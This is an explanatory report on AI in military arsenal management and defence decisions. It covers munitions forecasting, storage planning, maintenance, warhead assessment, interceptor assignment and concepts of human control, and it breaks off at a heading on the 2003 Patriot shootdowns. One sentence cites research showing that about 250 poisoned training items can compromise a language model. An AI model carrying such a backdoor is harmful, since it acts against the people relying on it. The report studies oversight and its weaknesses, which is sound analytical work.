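# AI in the management of weapons arsenals and in national defence decisions: human control and regulation

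## What it means for AI to manage an arsenal, and why that is a governance question

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) at almost every stage in the life of a weapon, from ordering its spare parts to proposing what it should hit. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, lists predictive maintenance, logistics, target recognition and nuclear command and control among the areas where militaries are now introducing AI. Here, "arsenal management" covers stocking, storing and maintaining weapons, allocating them, assigning them to targets and authorising their use.

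Public debate has focused on the far end of that chain, especially on autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Much of the software elsewhere in the chain is decision support, which gives a person an assessment, forecast or recommendation but does not itself carry out the action. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI launched by the Dutch foreign ministry, says such systems describe a situation, predict how it will develop or prescribe what to do about it. Their use raises questions about how much a person still controls, and whether any rule ensures that control, well before anyone fires a weapon.

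### One missile, five functions

A hypothetical guided missile, one of a few hundred of its type, is stored in a depot and built to strike targets on land. Although the missile is invented, software similar to that used in getting it to a launcher exists.

Managing an arsenal starts with keeping stock. Software counts what the depots hold, forecasts how fast units will use it up and suggests what to reorder. GC REAIM notes that France already automates part of this work with programs that help manage military equipment in warehouses. People still decide how large a reserve the country wants and sign the orders. But if the forecast for a type of missile is too low, the factory gets a smaller order, and a year later the country has fewer of those missiles.

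Maintenance software reads sensor data and repair logs and flags the parts likely to fail. One such system is the US Air Force's Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, which *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys along with many others. A technician still inspects the missile and declares it fit or unfit, but the software's ranking affects which missiles the technician opens up.

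Next someone has to divide the stock between units or regions. A commander sets the priorities, and a planning program weighs forecast needs against trucks, storage space and distance to produce a distribution plan, which the commander approves. Suppose the plan sends this missile north and a lighter type, with a smaller warhead, south. If an officer in the north later faces a target beside an apartment block, the only options are to fire the heavy missile or not to fire, although nobody who approved the plan thought of it as a decision about civilians.

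Once the missile is with its unit, software can pair it with a target. Mathematicians call this weapon-target assignment, the problem of distributing a limited number of weapons over several targets. GC REAIM gives the example of Singapore's armed forces, which are testing and gradually deploying a command system whose matching algorithms propose strike options from live data. An officer compares the options, checks the target, and chooses one option or none.

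The last function is authorising use. A person with the legal authority gives or withholds the order, and software shows that person what the target is, who is near it and how long the opportunity will last. This seems to be where the public draws the line on automation. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and autonomy. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

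Software at four earlier points has already narrowed the options that the authorising officer can approve. The officer can always refuse, but cannot approve a missile that is in another region or consider an option that the matching algorithm ranked too low to display. Governments have recognised something like this for nuclear weapons. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, the 2024 blueprint that a summit of states adopted, calls for human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which covers the preparation as well as the order.

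For conventional weapons, the early functions get less attention. GC REAIM scored each military activity on how far it differs from civilian practice, whether failure endangers life, how much it depends on machine learning, and how easily its errors spread into other activities. Command and control scored high on all four. Logistics scored low on difference from civilian practice and moderate on the rest, and the commission called it less of a priority in itself. That ranking is fair when each function is considered separately, since a bad spare-parts forecast usually does no more than waste money and reduce readiness. It fits the missile case less well, because there the harm comes from a logistics plan that nobody checks again when the target appears.

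### How the software fails

Wood and colleagues would like people to stop saying "AI" in these debates, because a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. The missile example supports their argument, since the missile can encounter at least four kinds of software on its way, and a check that catches errors in one may miss errors in the next.

Stock and maintenance software relies on statistical forecasting, which extends patterns in past records. Its characteristic weakness is survivor bias. A part that fails catastrophically often destroys the platform and the data with it, so the records hold mostly mild failures and the part looks safer than it is. An enemy also changes conditions on purpose, which makes past patterns poor predictors. Some sensible choices don't appear in the records at all. In a war of attrition, for example, commanders may give a vehicle only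 minimal repairs because they expect to lose it soon.

Constraint solvers do the planning. A person specifies a goal and a set of limits, and the solver searches for the plan that scores best within them. The solver need not learn from data, so survivor bias is not a danger in the solver itself, but errors in the goal, the limits or the input figures can still produce a bad plan. Suppose planners have 100 missiles and forecast that the north will need 70 and the south 30, give or take 20. A simple solver receives only the numbers 70 and 30, allocates the missiles to match, and reports the plan as optimal. If each region turns out to need 50, the south is 20 short, and the plan gave no warning of that risk.

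Image recognition is used in intelligence analysis and sometimes in a missile's seeker. It tends to fail on scenes unlike those in its training data, and it produces false positives, which here means a strike on the wrong thing. The Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, carries an algorithm for capturing fixed targets that its makers trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues point out that this many frames of film would last less than ten hours, and they doubt that it is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills vary far more than neighbouring frames of a film. Still, it shows that the size of a training set is a poor guide to how the algorithm will handle snow, smoke, or a tractor under a tarpaulin.

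Large language models, which generate text by predicting likely next words, are general-purpose, so staff can use them for many tasks, such as summarising reports or searching regulations. They can fabricate information or replace a legal term with one that means nearly the same in ordinary English but something different in law. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned items in the training data were enough to compromise a model. They are much less concerned about the Pentagon's GAMECHANGER, which uses a language model mainly to find policy documents and rarely to write anything. The same kind of model can pose a modest or a serious risk, depending on how an office uses it.

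### Who is in control

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves the particular action. It has a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The usual example of a human on the loop is a ship's close-in gun, which fires automatically at incoming missiles while the crew can switch it off.

Requiring a person to approve or monitor a system's actions doesn't guarantee much control. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can turn approval into a formality, and someone who only monitors a system loses track of the situation and finds it harder to step in. Jungherr and colleagues judge control by whether the person can understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time, intervene when it goes wrong and answer for the outcome. The screen layout also affects the person's judgement.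 If a missile's proposed target appears first, in red, with a confidence score of 94 per cent, the officer reviewing it no longer starts from a neutral position.

The demanding version of human control is usually called meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand, decide on and be answerable for a use of force. The term grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons and has no single originator, according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025). States and authors define it differently. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) defines it as humans making all the moral decisions. That definition is clear enough at the moment of launch but much less clear in the depot, where someone would first have to notice that sending the heavy missile north was a moral decision.

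*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier reviews that found four elements common to most definitions. First, operators need training and information they can use. Second, they need a working means of intervening and enough time to use it. Third, engineers must have tested the system until its behaviour is predictable and reliable. Fourth, a framework of accountability must cover the system's whole life, from design to scrapping.

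### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless want to drop the term. In their view, "control" implies continuous supervision, which gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive and depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. Devitt (2023) introduced that phrase in *Meaningful human command*, suggesting that commanders write directives in advance for what a system may do in given circumstances, much as patients write directives for their future medical care. The 2026 version builds on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates the purpose, limits and desired result of a mission and leaving the method to them. A machine would receive its orders in the same form, and could even divide the mission into parts and assign them to other machines.

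Its authors expect some practical gains, since a machine with clear orders can carry on when its communications link fails. They also expect responsibility to be easier to assign, because armies already assign it through the chain of command. They think the idea applies to every military use of AI, which would include managing depots and planning distribution as well as using weapons. They concede that mutual trust, one pillar of mission command, has no counterpart in a machine.

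Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a driverless vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital. Its orders are to notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, the message does not get through, and the vehicle goes ahead; the commander approves the detour partway along. Hepworth and colleagues count this as disciplined initiative, which may be right when a casualty is on board. But if the vehicle had carried a missile, and the limit had concerned civilians near the target, approval after launch would have been useless. "Command" seems a reasonable standard for moving and repairing weapons. For firing them, it does not settle the case that worries people most, in which the machine reaches the limit of its orders and cannot get a response from its commander.

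### Why ordinary oversight may fall short

Businesses also use forecasts and solvers, and audits are mostly enough to oversee them. One difference is that a retailer who misjudges demand can correct the figure the next week, while a missile strike cannot be undone. The usual way of improving software, by letting it make mistakes and learning from them, would therefore get people killed.

Speed makes checking harder. An officer who needs ten minutes to examine a proposed target can check six in an hour. If software proposes sixty in that hour, the officer must either spend one minute on each or let a queue build up. According to press reports that Jungherr and colleagues cite, AI-enabled target selection let American forces hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time during the 2026 air strikes against Iran. Speed also creates a danger between hostile states, because leaders with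 less time to read an opponent's intentions may mistake a precaution for an attack.

When something goes wrong, responsibility is hard to assign. An engineer chose the training data, a planner wrote the solver's goal, a logistics officer approved the plan and a commander gave the order, and each reasonably assumed that the others had done their part. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from working out what happened. Wood and colleagues had to infer the likely uses of some systems because so much is classified, and researchers cannot count a system's errors if they cannot establish what it does. In Europe, civilian regulation will not fill this gap because the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

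Rivalry discourages states from fixing this alone. A government that adds a review step slows its own decisions and cannot see whether its opponent has added one too. GC REAIM describes how uncertainty about an adversary's AI increases fear and pressure to escalate. The public may reason in a similar way. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who see AI as risky to oppose its military use, but found them somewhat more supportive, possibly because they think it is necessary if others have it.

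Militaries depend on private suppliers more for AI than they did for older weapons. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes five ways a company can shape military decisions without formal authority. The company can build restrictions into the product, change the model in an update, withdraw or reprice the service, or hide the system's workings from the customer's auditors. It can also influence what staff expect, because they get used to whatever the product does well. An update can, for instance, reorder a list of missile targets overnight, even though the same officer remains in the loop. The paper is conceptual and does not measure these effects.

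### The case for leaving it to existing law and command

There is, however, a respectable argument that armies need no special regime. People decide to build, buy, deploy and switch on every such system, so Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human responsibility always exists, and that talk of an "accountability gap" rests largely on weapons nobody has yet fielded. The law of war applies whatever the technology, and it already includes a duty to review new weapons. Commanders have always relied on subordinates and instruments that make mistakes.

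The software may also have benefits. GC REAIM lists better allocation of resources, fewer soldiers in danger, and help in estimating civilian harm before an attack. Faster processing of warning data could give leaders more time to think in a crisis. Even the distribution plan could do some good if a planner set the solver to keep some smaller warheads within reach of every city.

The commission adds that AI-assisted targeting has so far worked less well in practice than in theory, with repeated failures that include misclassifying civilians as combatants. These failures are serious evidence against the optimists, but they do not show whether the same staff, equally hurried, would have made fewer mistakes without the software. Secrecy makes it very hard for outsiders to make that comparison.

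Existing command structures are adequate only where someone has written the general duty of human oversight into daily procedure. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tested this by taking an imagined targeting program through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI give substantial direction on human oversight, but the purchasing rules require no document on it and set no standard criterion for it when officials decide whether a program may continue.

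## Forecasting, storing and maintaining munitions

The US Army and Air Force have publicly described several tools they use to forecast, store and maintain munitions, but usually without the details an auditor would want.

### The Quarterly Resupply Model

American bases draw their training ammunition from local supply points, which large depots refill. Under a process dating from 2002, the depots refilled them every month based on what units expected to need over the next 90 days. Units asked for far more than they needed. Thrasher (2021), in *Moving Munitions and Saving Money*, gives the example of one large supply point whose units forecast a need for 22.1 million rifle rounds a year and drew about 8 million. It held 6.5 million on average when 2.6 million would have been enough. The excess took work to receive, inspect and store, and it would be in the wrong place if a war broke out and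 the depots had to ship ammunition abroad. Units have a reason to over-order, because a unit that runs short has to cancel training, while one that orders too much presumably faces little penalty.

Joint Munitions Command, which then ran the depots, responded with the Quarterly Resupply Model (QRM). The first version replaced the units' forecasts with the average quantity issued over the previous three years, plus a 30-day reserve, with deliveries every quarter. It used no machine learning. The command tried this at two large supply points from June 2020. Over three rounds of deliveries, the number of trucks fell by 37 per cent and the weight of ammunition in store by 22 per cent.

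Feldman (2025) reports in *Joint Munitions Command's resupply model aims to revolutionize ammo logistics* that by September 2024 the command had a machine-learning version of the model working for 79 ammunition supply activities in the continental United States. From January to August 2024 it produced nearly 27,300 forecasts with a "prediction accuracy rate" of 74 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the older Total Ammunition Management Information System (TAMIS). According to Stars and Stripes, TAMIS calculates requirements, routes units' requests, collects figures on what they fire and prepares forecasts.

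The QRM also sets reorder points, which help staff decide when to send a shipment outside the quarterly cycle. LMI, the contractor that built the model, also lists "reorder automation" among its features, but neither the company nor the Army explains which orders, if any, go out without a person's approval.

### What 74 per cent might mean

The Army has not published its definition of accuracy. A forecast could count as accurate if it came within 10 per cent of actual use, came within 30 per cent, or avoided a shortage, and each definition would give a different score.

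The most likely explanation is that 74 per cent is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the model did better than the older, human forecasts. The contractor, LMI, describes the figure this way in *AI-Enabled Forecasting Transforms Munitions Stockpiling and Saves Millions of Dollars*, an undated case study. The Army's two percentages also add up to 99, which is about what one would expect if each were a share of wins, with a few ties. If so, the figure doesn't measure how close the forecasts were to actual use. When a base uses 500 rounds, a forecast of 1,500 beats a forecast of 2,000, but it is still three times too high.

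LMI also claims that forecasting error fell by more than 40 per cent, but does not name the measure of error. Accenture (2019), in a study for the Defense Logistics Agency, listed both percentage error and error by dollar value. The choice matters because, by dollar value, one missing guided missile can outweigh thousands of missing cartridges. Wheaton (2025), in *For predictive and prescriptive analytics, JMC wins first place*, names several standard error measures that Joint Munitions Command staff used for a budget-forecasting model.

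The units' own forecasts are also a rather weak benchmark. At least at Thrasher's example site, units had been asking for nearly three times what they drew, so a simple three-year average would have beaten many of their forecasts too. The Army does not appear to have published a test of the machine-learning model against that average, which would show what the machine learning adds.

Few results have been published since then. The 27,300 forecasts date from before the full rollout, and *Joint Munitions Command updates AMC about key initiatives* (Wheaton, 2024) had already given similar figures. Feldman wrote in 2025 that shipment frequency, inventory accuracy and effects on training would be monitored, but the Army does not seem to have released the findings. LMI reports savings well above the value of its contract and projects a double-digit percentage fall in annual shipping costs.

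The organisation and software around the model have changed. In June 2026 the Army folded Joint Munitions Command into its Sustainment Command (Wheaton, 2026, *Casing of Colors*). It planned to replace TAMIS with a successor, TACTMIS, on 30 October (Stassis, 2026, *US Army fields new system for sweeping munitions planning, management*). In September it gave Palantir a contract to replace nine older ammunition systems with one, and the quality of vendors' forecasting models was one of the selection criteria (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*). It is unclear whether the new system will keep the QRM. The 74-to-25 comparison can be repeated only if the old forecasts have been kept.

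### How a reorder point works

A reorder point is the stock level at which staff should send for more. The Army has not published the QRM's formula, so the following is an illustration that uses the standard textbook one:

R = dL + zσ√L

The reorder point is R = dL + zσ√L, where d is mean weekly demand, L is the lead time in weeks between ordering and delivery, σ is the standard deviation of weekly demand, and z is a safety factor, set higher for more caution. The first term, dL, is what the base expects to use while it waits for delivery. The second is safety stock, which grows with the square root of L because busy and quiet weeks partly cancel out, provided that demand in one week is independent of demand in the next.

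Suppose a base uses an average of 100 rounds of one type per week, with a standard deviation of 30, and delivery takes four weeks. If demand follows a normal distribution, a z-score of 1.645 gives a 5 per cent risk of running out before the delivery arrives. Expected use over the four weeks is 400 rounds and the safety stock is 1.645 × 30 × √4, or about 99, so the base should reorder when stock falls to about 499.

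Suppose the model wrongly forecasts demand of 80 rounds a week. The reorder point falls to about 419. Real demand over the four weeks still averages 400, with a standard deviation of 60, so the base has only 19 rounds more than average demand. The true risk of running out is about 38 per cent, but the software still reports 5 per cent.

Overestimating demand does much less harm. If the model puts demand at 120, the base reorders at about 579 and the risk drops to roughly 0.1 per cent, but the base has to store 80 extra rounds. This partly justifies the units' old habit of over-ordering, though it hardly justifies ordering 22 million rounds to use 8 million.

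LMI notes that users can set the acceptable risk of running out. In the example, cutting that risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises z to 2.326 and the reorder point to about 540. Because this setting determines how often a unit may run out, a commander should choose it rather than leave the installation default in place.

No value of z protects against a different kind of demand. If fighting tripled consumption to 300 a week, 499 rounds would last less than 12 days of the four-week wait. The QRM learns from records of past consumption at home bases, mostly for training, and these contain little that would predict a war.

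### Deciding where to put it

Storing ammunition is harder than storing most goods because one crate can set off the next. The US Air Force has an app for planning munitions storage, Automated Master Storage Planning (A-MSP). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Using AI to Plan Storage for Munitions* describes its rollout across Global Strike Command, which operates the country's bombers and land-based nuclear missiles. The app handles all types of conventional munitions but not nuclear weapons, which the command manages separately.

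A-MSP is built around a constraint solver, the same kind of software that can produce a distribution plan. A user enters the base's storage buildings and what each may hold. The safety rules specify which munitions must be kept a certain distance apart and which must be stored together, and the user may also need some items within quick reach. The solver then looks for the layout that uses the space best without breaking a rule.

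Munitions teams used to do this planning with manuals and graph paper. Virtualitics, the contractor that developed the app, claims that it cuts planning from weeks to minutes and has saved more than 50,000 working hours. The company also says that the app can show how it arrived at a plan. This matters more for oversight than the time saved, because a munitions specialist can then check the plan against the rulebook.

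The Army built its own planning tool for ammunition sites in the field and released it in January 2026. Vaccaro, Vohra and Lovato (2026), in *CASCOM delivers data-informed decision-making tools to Soldiers*, say that it reduces design time by up to 97.5 per cent and nearly eliminates the risk of human error. All three work for the Army organisations involved. They give the example of a base in Iraq where rockets and mortars set off more than 355 short tons of ammunition in October 2006. The explosions lasted over 13 hours but caused no casualties. That site had been laid out by hand, which suggests that people were already good at the job, if slow.

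Storage-planning software moves human error into the data and the rules, so saying that it "nearly eliminates" such error is an overstatement. For explosives that detonate all at once, standard safety distances grow roughly with the cube root of the explosive weight, so eight times the explosive needs twice the distance. If someone enters a bomb at an eighth of its true explosive weight, the software will accept half the proper distance at every base that uses that entry, whereas a person planning by hand would make the mistake at only one base.

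The Army owns its planner and built it on software licences it already had. Buying a separate system would have cost an estimated $4.9 million. Ownership should also make it easier to inspect the planner's rules and control changes to them, which addresses part of Wei and Shu's worry about suppliers altering a product after the sale.

### Predicting what will break

Predictive maintenance means repairing a part when evidence suggests it needs repair, rather than on a fixed schedule or after it breaks down. The Pentagon has a strong reason to want this, since spending on weapon maintenance is nearly $90 billion a year, according to *Military Readiness* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

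Two decades after the Pentagon's first memo on predictive maintenance, GAO auditors found that the services were running pilot projects but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022) attributed the slow progress to weak oversight, a lack of concrete objectives and little support among maintainers. GAO's *Military Readiness* made 16 recommendations to the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force.

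GAO's findings from 2025 and 2026 cover military readiness more broadly and don't measure how well any AI tool predicts failures. In 2025 GAO counted over 100 readiness recommendations in its recent reports and said that the Pentagon still had work to do on most of them. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2026, it said that readiness had degraded over two decades (GAO, 2026). That May, Diana Maurer, a director at GAO, told a panel that maintenance delays, parts shortages and a lack of trained staff had reduced the share of weapons fit for their missions (Luckenbaugh, 2026, *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*). Such problems can reduce a fleet's readiness even when forecasts of failures are excellent, because maintenance crews may lack the spare parts or the time to fit them.

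The Pentagon's response includes an AI tool called Monument, which identifies what is limiting the readiness of each weapon system. Patrick Kelleher, the official responsible for materiel readiness, told the same panel that it lets planners say how much readiness would rise if they bought, for instance, five of a certain component. He hopes such figures will help maintenance compete for funding. They probably will, but problems that are hard to quantify may then lose funding to those that Monument can express as a percentage. Kelleher acknowledged that the department lacks the workforce to do the repairs it has planned and that there is no quick fix.

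Munitions are harder to monitor than aircraft engines because they mostly sit in storage, whereas an engine produces sensor readings every time it runs. Inspectors therefore have to look for defects directly. According to Wheaton's 2024 account, Joint Munitions Command planned to explore AI for reading X-ray and CT images of ammunition in the 2025 budget year, and to reconsider which inspection points were still worth checking.

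Such software is hard to use well when defects are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 rounds in a batch of 100,000 are defective, and that the software catches 95 per cent of the defective rounds but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. It will flag 95 defective rounds and 4,995 sound ones, and miss five defective rounds. An inspector who finds that fewer than two in a hundred alarms are real may soon start approving flagged rounds without checking them. Any test of the real software would have to report both missed defects and false alarms.

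### Ageing nuclear warheads

Nuclear warheads are the hardest munitions to check because the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. As its warheads age, plutonium decays, high explosives change, and plastics give off gases that can damage other parts. Each year technicians take apart a few warheads to examine them. The directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, then report whether the arsenal is still safe and reliable, and whether they need an underground test to settle a doubt.

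The laboratories use machine learning to learn more from the evidence they have. Image recognition can help look for cracks or gaps in scans of old components. A detailed physics simulation may occupy a supercomputer for days, but a neural network trained on many finished runs can approximate the result almost at once. Scientists can then vary the density of a material or the width of a gap thousands of times, find out which changes matter, and save the full simulation for the worrying cases. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its general-purpose reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three laboratories.

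A network that matches the simulation perfectly can still be wrong about the warhead, because the simulation may be wrong. The United States carried out a little over a thousand nuclear tests, mostly on newly built devices. A component that has aged for 40 years lies outside the range of those tests, where machine learning tends to be least reliable. The laboratories therefore need other ways to check the network's predictions. They can examine dismantled warheads, run experiments that compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and have a second team of scientists redo the analysis with different methods.

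False reassurance from the software would leave a country relying on weapons that might not work or might not be safe, while a false alarm could lead to an expensive rebuild or strengthen calls to resume testing. The software has no part in authorising a launch, but leaders would rely on the assessment it supports when judging what their arsenal could do.

### Oversight for tools that never fire

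Rules for autonomous weapons mostly do not cover this software, and a civilian tool for forecasting inventory would probably fall outside the high-risk category of the EU AI Act. That may be reasonable. Requiring a person to approve every output would achieve little. LMI says the QRM produces more than 6,000 forecasts a month, so spending five minutes on each would take more than 500 hours of review each month.

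Having staff review only some of the forecasts looks more promising. Thrasher found that the worst 10 per cent of the units' forecasts accounted for 75 per cent of the total gap between the munitions forecast and those issued. If the model's errors are concentrated in the same way, which the Army has not shown, staff could let routine orders for rifle rounds through without review and spend their time on unusual forecasts and on weapons that take years to replace.

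Even a careful reviewer needs decent records. U.S. Army's *EBS-C* describes a clerk printing out a file so that a munitions handler could fetch a can of cartridges. The EBS-C program was supposed to give more than 80 supply points a single system, but the Army declined to continue the contract in May 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Army walks away from business system consolidation contract* (2026). The Palantir contract followed four months later. Terrill also cites an Army journal article that criticizes lower-level forecasts for relying on assumptions and historical trends instead of the training calendar. A machine-learning model that relies on past consumption can have the same fault unless someone gives it the training calendar.

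Audits should compare forecasts with what units later used for each type of munition, since good average accuracy can hide poor forecasts for a critical missile. NCMS, an American manufacturing research consortium, describes a project that would partly do this. It aims to find gaps in the data and to test a logistics tool against historical and live records before refining it. The results would be more convincing if the auditors also compared the tool's forecasts with a simple average of the same data.

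Tampering deserves more attention than it usually gets in logistics. In the reorder example, lowering the demand estimate by a fifth raised the risk of running out from 5 to 38 per cent. An enemy who could alter consumption records might raise the risk in the same way, and each day's figures would look plausible. Leaks are also dangerous, because storage plans reveal where the explosives are, and A-MSP lets users download theirs to a tablet. Access controls and a log of changes help against both tampering and leaks. An occasional physical count helps to detect tampering, because an intruder in the database cannot change the stock itself.

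Deciding who should be able to override the forecast is harder. A unit may know about an exercise that the model has no record of, so it needs a way to ask for more. But if every unit can override the model freely, units will go back to inflating their requests. A sensible compromise would let a named officer override the forecast with a stated reason, and later compare the override with actual use. Units whose overrides were usually right would get more freedom to make them.

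A commander who never sees a forecast still cannot overrule it. Payne and Tan (2026), in *From Reactive to Proactive*, describe how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps linked artillery firing records to the Maven Smart System, its command and targeting software. Staff who choose targets need to know how much ammunition is left, and the link gave them nearly live figures during an exercise in August 2025. The two officers acknowledge that gun crews type in the rounds by hand, so the corps still needs ordinary stock reports to verify what it has. They also acknowledge that the forecast assumes units fire their whole permitted allowance every day and every resupply mission gets through.

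The first of those assumptions can make stocks look too low. If a battalion is allowed to fire 200 rounds a day but fires 80, a five-day forecast will understate the remaining stock by 600 rounds. The second assumption can make stocks look too high. Either way, the forecast may lead staff to drop a target, or to choose a different weapon for it, before the commander sees the list. Payne and Tan also want to show beside each target how much ammunition an attack on it is expected to use. This would help a corps ration scarce missiles, but it would also give a weak forecast more influence over what the corps attacks.

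Forecasts can also affect what a country buys over the longer run. Payne and Tan imagine that firing a round could one day automatically trigger a production requirement at a factory. Past consumption would be a poor guide for that. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* shows requests for one type of Patriot interceptor, a weapon in short supply, rising from 341 to 3,203 in a single budget year. No three-year average would have produced that jump. Human planners have not solved the problem either. *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reports that the GAO found no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements.

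A modest remedy would be to show the commander counted stock and forecast stock separately, along with the assumptions behind the forecast and the name of the officer who accepted them.

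## Assigning interceptors to incoming missiles

Armed forces automated air defence earlier than most other uses of weapons because crews have little time to react. A ballistic missile falling at 2 kilometres a second covers 100 kilometres in 50 seconds. In that time, the crew and their equipment must detect it on radar, identify it, predict where it will land, and launch an interceptor early enough to reach it. A crew working by hand cannot do this for twenty missiles arriving together.

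*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the American approach back to Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s. Once authorised, Safeguard's computer ran the battle more or less on its own. That was a reasonable design for a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would tolerate a high risk of mistakes. Patriot, the Army's mobile air and missile defence system, entered service in 1984 with an automatic mode adapted from Safeguard's. But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly and civilian aircraft fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use that mode.

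The Army's practice changed once upgrades let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, with a success rate that scientists later disputed. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the war left the Army far too confident in the system. He described the dangers in a 1992 working paper, but it had no effect.

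### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic

Patriot has a naval counterpart in Aegis, which tracks aircraft and missiles from US warships and guides interceptors to them. Both systems can query a radar track by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare what each system can do by itself:

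| Level | Patriot | Aegis | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Manual identification | Manual identification | Judges whether each track is friendly, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification | Automatic identification mode | Separate rules for IFF queries, identification and removing false tracks | Decides what to do about the tracks that the software has labelled |
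| Semi-automatic engagement | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" | Fires, or declines to fire, at threats the software has picked out |
| Automatic engagement | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" | Can halt an engagement that the system has started |

In semi-automatic engagement, a human must authorise firing (human in the loop), while in automatic engagement the system can fire without authorisation but a human supervises and can intervene (human on the loop). Aegis crews can switch on some of the rules separately. According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

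The US Army and Navy also operated similar systems differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy had several sailors identifying tracks even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and taught them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty. Both practices fit within US policy, which exempts supervised defences of this kind from its senior-level review of autonomous weapons.

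### Who gets the second interceptor

When there are not enough interceptors to make every target safe, someone has to share them out. The usual mathematical form of weapon-target assignment is:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Nⱼ for every j

Here Vᵢ is the value of whatever incoming missile i would destroy, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that one interceptor of type j stops that missile. The software chooses xᵢⱼ, the number of type-j interceptors to fire at missile i, without exceeding the stock Nⱼ. The product is the chance that every shot at missile i misses. Multiplying that chance by Vᵢ and summing over all missiles gives the expected loss.

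Suppose a battery has four identical interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying its target, and two missiles are incoming. One is heading for a city and the other for a base, which planners have valued at 10 and 4. If the battery assigns two interceptors to each missile, each missile has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of getting through, and the expected loss is 0.09 × 10 + 0.09 × 4 = 1.26. If it assigns three to the missile heading for the city and one to the other, the expected loss is higher, at 0.027 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.47.

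The even split is better even though the city is given more than twice the weight of the base. Two shots already remove most of the danger to the city, so a third would reduce the expected loss by only 0.63, while a second shot for the base reduces it by 0.84.

That second shot is worth 0.21 times the value of the base, so the program assigns the interceptor to the city instead once the base's value falls below 3. The base has a 9 per cent chance of being hit if its value is set at 3.1, and a 30 per cent chance if it is set at 2.9. A small change to a number that someone typed in weeks earlier more than triples the danger to the people on the base, and the operator sees only a recommendation that is optimal by the program's measure.

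Whoever assigns values to the defended places decides who is defended, before any operator acts. Commanders have always had to rank the places they defend, and giving every place the same value would also be a choice. But a ranked list is easier to challenge than scores such as 10 and 4, because the scores don't show whether the planners were counting residents, aircraft or the political shock of a hit. The Pentagon has already had to set such priorities for Golden Dome, the missile shield it is building for the US homeland. According to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*, the first phase focuses on defending against strikes meant to kill American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue state.

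Real assignment problems are much bigger. There are about 10⁶⁵ ways to assign 50 different interceptors to 20 missiles, and no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time, so programs compute good approximations instead. An operator cannot check the arithmetic in a crisis. Other people could check the values and the kill probabilities beforehand, and human control over this function probably has to come from those checks.

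The kill probabilities need checking because the formula treats misses as independent. Suppose a shared fault, such as a bad radar track, makes every shot miss in a tenth of engagements, and a single interceptor's overall chance of a kill is still 0.7. Three shots would then leave the city with an 11 per cent chance of being hit, compared with 2.7 per cent in the simple model.

The formula also covers only a single salvo. If the crew can fire one interceptor at each missile, check the results, and use the other two on any missiles that survive, the expected loss falls from 1.26 to about 0.64, and the crew saves one interceptor on average. This requires a reliable way to tell a hit from a miss and enough time for a second shot. Faster software can provide some of that time, which is one of the better arguments for automation.

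There is a more basic gap. The formula has no term for a track that is not a missile at all.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

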